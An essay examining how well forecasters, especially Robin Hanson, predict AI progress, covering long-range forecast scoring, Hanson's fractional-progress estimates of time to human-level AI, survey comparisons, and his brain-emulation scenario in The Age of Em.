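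Conditional forecasts are hard to score because the condition may never come true. Even a correct one can mislead people about causes. If a recession makes voters throw out the government, a forecaster can correctly predict that the economy will be weak if the government changes, even though the new government didn't cause the weakness. The institute is using a computer strategy game to measure whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real economy.

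Forecasters have also been weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

A good record doesn't necessarily persuade people either. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was funding heavily. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems probably aren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's stubbornness. His excuse has some merit, since AI experts have beaten superforecasters on AI before, but Hanson would also expect it from someone with hopes for the future.

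### Forecasts decades ahead

Muehlhauser later looked for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn little from past attempts. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline method to compare their forecasts with. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the superforecasters, didn't provide the missing evidence, because most of its questions covered only the next one to six months.

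He also prodded Tetlock to write up much longer-range forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated which countries' borders would change or which regions would break away.

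Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else. Predicting no change anywhere would have scored about 0.08. On borders the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference. Professional standing was therefore a good guide to accuracy on proliferation but not on borders, and only scoring the forecasts revealed this. These mixed results are probably the best evidence available on Hanson's hope that professionals can recognise good work about the distant future.

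The results on nuclear proliferation are impressive for 25-year forecasts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that if someone picked one country that became a nuclear power and one that didn't, specialists would have given the higher probability to the right country about 97% of the time, and generalists 89%. The follow-up attributes this to fairly easy questions and unusually able participants. To give forecasters a chance, Tetlock and colleagues had chosen things that change slowly. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, and the participants answered quickly on a coarse scale, with 65% of their answers at zero.

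Short-range skill was some evidence of long-range skill. Specialists had an edge in the shorter forecasts on proliferation but not on borders, and accuracy fell more slowly on proliferation as the forecasts reached further ahead. So a good five-year record is some reason to trust a person's 25-year forecasts on the same subject, at least if the subject changes slowly.

The AI Digest survey offers a more direct check. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 2025 questions. The group that expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests have to do with AGI.

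## Two of Hanson's forecasts worked through

Both forecasts in this section come from outside the interview. Hanson published the first, an estimate of how long human-level AI will take, on his blog in 2012. The second is his scenario of a world run by brain emulations, which he was still drafting when he spoke to Muehlhauser.

### The fractional-progress estimate

At an AI conference in August 2012, Hanson tried to judge how far the field had come since he worked in it. He guessed that in twenty years it had covered 5–10% of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, at least in the areas that use probability, and that it hadn't noticeably sped up. The other veterans he asked there roughly agreed.

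If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. At 5% the total is 400 years, with 380 left, and at 10% it is 200 years, with 180 left. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

He kept putting the question to people with long experience of a subfield. By October 2013 he had recorded these answers:

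| Who answered | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and others at the conference | Probability in AI | 5–10% | 180–380 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
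| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction, such as timetabling | Already past human level | 0 |

Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around whatever had succeeded. This is a sensible precaution, though such a survey can miss a new approach that spans several of the old fields.

The percentages are also very rough, because nobody has a scale to measure the distance to human-level ability. In 2016 Henry Kautz put progress in language at 10%, half of Cardie's figure, which adds a hundred years to the forecast.

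### Why a larger survey gave a much shorter wait

The research group AI Impacts applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts human-level AI as arriving when the median subfield gets there, and measures the wait from 2020:

| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
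| Hanson's informal survey, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |

Experience explains part of the gap. Hanson asked only people with about twenty years in their field, and the veterans' answers in the 2016 survey also imply a much longer wait. Veterans may know better how hard the problems are. But if most of the progress was recent, a veteran's average includes slow early years that a newcomer never saw. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whom to trust, and eight veterans are too few to show which is right.

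The choice of subfield also matters. Hanson's respondents covered areas missing from the 2016 survey, such as reasoning by analogy. Within the 2016 survey, people who described their field as machine learning in general implied a wait of 32 years, while those who named a narrow specialty implied 44. This is odd, because a machine can hardly reach human level at the whole field before it reaches human level at the specialties within it.

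The assumption of a constant pace matters most, and many of the respondents rejected it. In the 2016 survey, 67% said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Four of the nine people who answered this question for Hanson said the same. All four spoke to him in 2014 or later, and three had noticed the acceleration only in the last few years. Two others, from 2014 and 2015, thought their fields were slowing down.

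A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a field covers 10% of the distance in 20 years, which is half a percentage point a year, and its pace then doubles smoothly every five years. The time *t* needed for the other 90% solves

0.5 × (5/ln 2) × (2^(*t*/5) − 1) = 90

and comes to about 23 years, where a constant pace would take 180. The acceleration would also be easy to miss. Ten years in, the field would have covered only about 21% of the distance. Someone who extended the average of those thirty years would still predict a wait of over a century, when the real one was about 13 years.

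FORECASTING a constant pace also requires an assumption about computing power. In the twenty years before Hanson's post, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If each further 5% needs another thousandfold increase, then 372 years of progress requires about 10^56 times as much computing power as in 2020. That is far more than anyone could build, and far more than evolution plausibly needed to produce human brains. More likely, the 5% was a poor measure of how much of the work was done.

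### Hanson's defence in 2019

In September 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He knew that AI researchers usually say 40 or 50 years when asked directly for a date, but he didn't believe them, partly because their answers change with the wording. In a survey, they gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do almost everything, even though employers will presumably use computers if they can do everything more cheaply.

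Hanson attributes this to people neglecting messy details when they think about something abstract and far away. Someone may feel sure they will have a happy marriage someday but have doubts about next week with their current partner. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one problem remembers the obstacles nobody has overcome, so Hanson trusts that person's account of past progress more than a predicted date for AI in general.

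Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed this among several possible reasons for the mismatch. She also suggested that Hanson might have nudged people towards his own view by surveying them in conversation, or that researchers expected a few fast-growing subfields to supply the full range of human skills. Progress since then supports the last suggestion, as a single language model can now translate, write software and tutor a student, tasks that used to belong to separate subfields.

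Hanson's other argument was about how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. If human-level AI could arrive in a single jump, then even with an average wait of 200 years, there would be about a 0.5% chance of it arriving next year. If it takes many small steps, a field that needed decades to get halfway won't do the rest in five years. He thought small steps were the norm. The speed of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly, and in every academic field the most-cited papers account for a small share of all citations. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top Go players, was a jump, but no bigger than earlier ones in computing.

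This is a decent argument against a sudden breakthrough, but it doesn't support a constant pace. In the made-up example above, the field has no sudden breakthrough and still finishes in 23 years.

Hanson said past progress is a guide only while researchers stay in a similar "regime", with the same kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. That condition no longer holds, because researchers now train very large general-purpose models, and a handful of companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment, much of it for AI. Hanson's method gave him no way to foresee this change, since people describing the last twenty years can't report a change that has barely begun.

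### The estimate in late 2026

At the pace Hanson described, AI would have covered, between 2012 and 2026, another 3.5–7% of the distance from its 1992 starting point to human level, for a total of about 9–17%. That is very hard to believe of systems that have solved a Millennium Prize problem and can forecast as well as superforecasters. Cardie's answer implied that AI would reach human-level language processing around 2093, but it has largely done so about 67 years early.

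Software is another example. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large programming jobs when the results are easy to check. This progress surprised even people who follow the field closely. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy expected that making AI agents work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who had published predictions for 2026 in mid-January found by February that those about software were much too conservative.

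Hanson instead measures AI progress by how much people pay for AI's work. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 was in the news, puts his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150. He was pretty sure it wouldn't come within thirty years and said he would happily bet on that. In 1983, impressive demonstrations had mistakenly persuaded him that human-level AI was near, and he left graduate school for Silicon Valley. He later learned that such demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950. He therefore looked at where the world economy's payments for work went. Most still went to people, much less to machines in general, less again to computers, and only a tiny share, rising very slowly, to AI.

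The share is still tiny, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output. Jobs have also been slow to change. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that the economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the American labour market by July 2026. Anyone who defines human-level AI by the jobs it can take over, as Muehlhauser was inclined to in 2013, can fairly say it hasn't arrived.

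But AI's share is no longer rising slowly. The leading companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025 and more than tripled in the first seven months of 2026. Income is also a late and incomplete sign of ability, because competition drives down the price of whatever machines do well. For example, computers do nearly all the world's arithmetic, but it brings in very little money. So this measure is useful for judging when AI will displace workers, but it can't justify the estimate of how fast AI's abilities would improve.

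Hanson still expects an enormous change eventually. A passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* places it "sometime in the next few centuries", most likely because of AI, after which the world economy might double every few months. He says in a recent Info-Tech Research Group interview, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, that he isn't that interested in the latest press releases and that today's language models could still develop in a vast number of directions.

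### The Age of Em

Hanson's second forecast, in *The Age of Em* (2016), is conditional on engineers learning to make cheap emulations of human brains before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. They would need to scan a brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell handles signals, and run the result on a fast enough computer. Hanson uses ordinary economics and other social science to predict what would follow.

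**Copying.** Training a lawyer takes decades, but once an em is trained, an employer needs only another computer to run a copy. Employers would therefore copy the best workers many times, and Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people.

**Wages.** Firms would keep making copies as long as an em earned more than it cost to run. Competition would then push wages down to about the cost of an em's computer, power and cooling. People couldn't live on such wages, so they would have to retire on whatever investments they owned.

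An em can think faster when it runs on more hardware. Hanson's typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so a network delay of a twentieth of a second feels like 50 seconds. Ems who work together would therefore crowd into a few dense cities.

A typical factory today produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but factories can't make the people who work in them. Once they can make workers too, the whole economy could double every few months. Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times as large after a year.

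Copies of the same person would form clans and trust each other more than they trust outsiders. An em with a busy day could make a copy to work for a few hours, then end it or retire it to a slower speed. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but a typical em would experience it as a thousand years or more.

Hanson's outside view of growth also suggests a similar speed. By his figures, humanity's capacity doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 20 years in the past century. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 in the first jump and 50 in the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between one and five months. Two past jumps are very little evidence, though, and we can't tell from them when the next one will come.

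### Steady work and new insight

In 2013, people had good reason to think that emulation would be easier to forecast than other AI. In its post on AGI impact experts, MIRI repeated the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's distinction between "grind", which is hard work and money, and "insight", which is new and unexpected ideas. Forecasters can estimate how long grind will take, but not when an insight will come. Emulation looked like mostly grind, since engineers would copy a brain without having to understand how it thinks, while other AI seemed to need insights.

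Hanson's own reason is that the space of possible AIs is vast, whereas social scientists already know a lot about human minds and can use that knowledge to start studying ems.

His reason still holds up, but the first one looks worse now. Much of AI's progress since 2012 has come from grind, as companies trained similar models with far more computing power and data. Emulation may need as much grind as people thought, but nobody has spent comparable sums on it. Even when a project needs only work and money, a forecaster has to predict whether someone will fund it.

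### If other AI comes first

Hanson's premise looks much less likely than it did in 2016. Brain emulation is still at the stage of mapping small brains. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. An emulation would also need much that a wiring diagram leaves out about how each cell responds to signals and changes with experience.

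When GPT-3 was new, Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. In the recent interview he still gives them a "substantial chance", though he now fears the em world will come later than he had hoped, mostly for reasons unrelated to language models. He thinks humanity has replaced many small cultures with a few large ones, which leaves too little competition between cultures to weed out bad values, and that our civilisation will probably decline before anyone builds ems.

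He also says the book didn't need a likely premise, because if the future deserves a hundred books, one can cover a scenario with a 1% chance. He included so much detail to show that it was possible, and readers complained of too much. The hundred-books argument is a fair defence of writing the book, but anyone who plans around it should give it only as much weight as the premise deserves.

Some of the deductions would still hold if other AI came first. Any AI that can do a worker's job at low cost can be copied, will push wages down through competition, and can staff the factories that build more of it. Hanson uses the same factory argument for AI in general. But the deductions about clans, retirement and the rest of em social life depend on ems having human minds. And if other AI had already transformed the economy, ems would arrive in a very different world from the one Hanson assumed.

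### Objections to the deductions

Someone who accepts the premise can still doubt what Hanson derives from it. Many readers found the em world dystopian. He replies that he was describing a realistic future, that its inhabitants could find their lives about as meaningful as people always have, and that many readers are bothered by how much capitalism it contains. His reply addresses their dislike of the forecast but not its accuracy.

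A more serious doubt is whether ems would let retired humans keep their property. Hanson compares those humans to today's pensioners. He thinks workers don't take pensioners' savings mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next. Ems who shared laws and financial markets with humans would have the same reason to leave them alone. But pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, while no em will become a biological human. The arrangement would also have to last a thousand years or more as a typical em experiences time, and Hanson himself stresses how much values change over such periods.

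The wage forecast depends on nobody limiting the number of copies. If most workers came from fewer than a thousand originals, a few hundred clans could agree to limit copying and keep wages up, or a government could require it. Hanson expects competition to prevent this. Yet he also says he has come to find it more plausible over the past decade that a world government or a shared world culture will enforce strict rules and block further growth. He calls this his biggest worry about the future. An authority strong enough to do that could also limit copying, and then ems might earn far more than it costs to run them.
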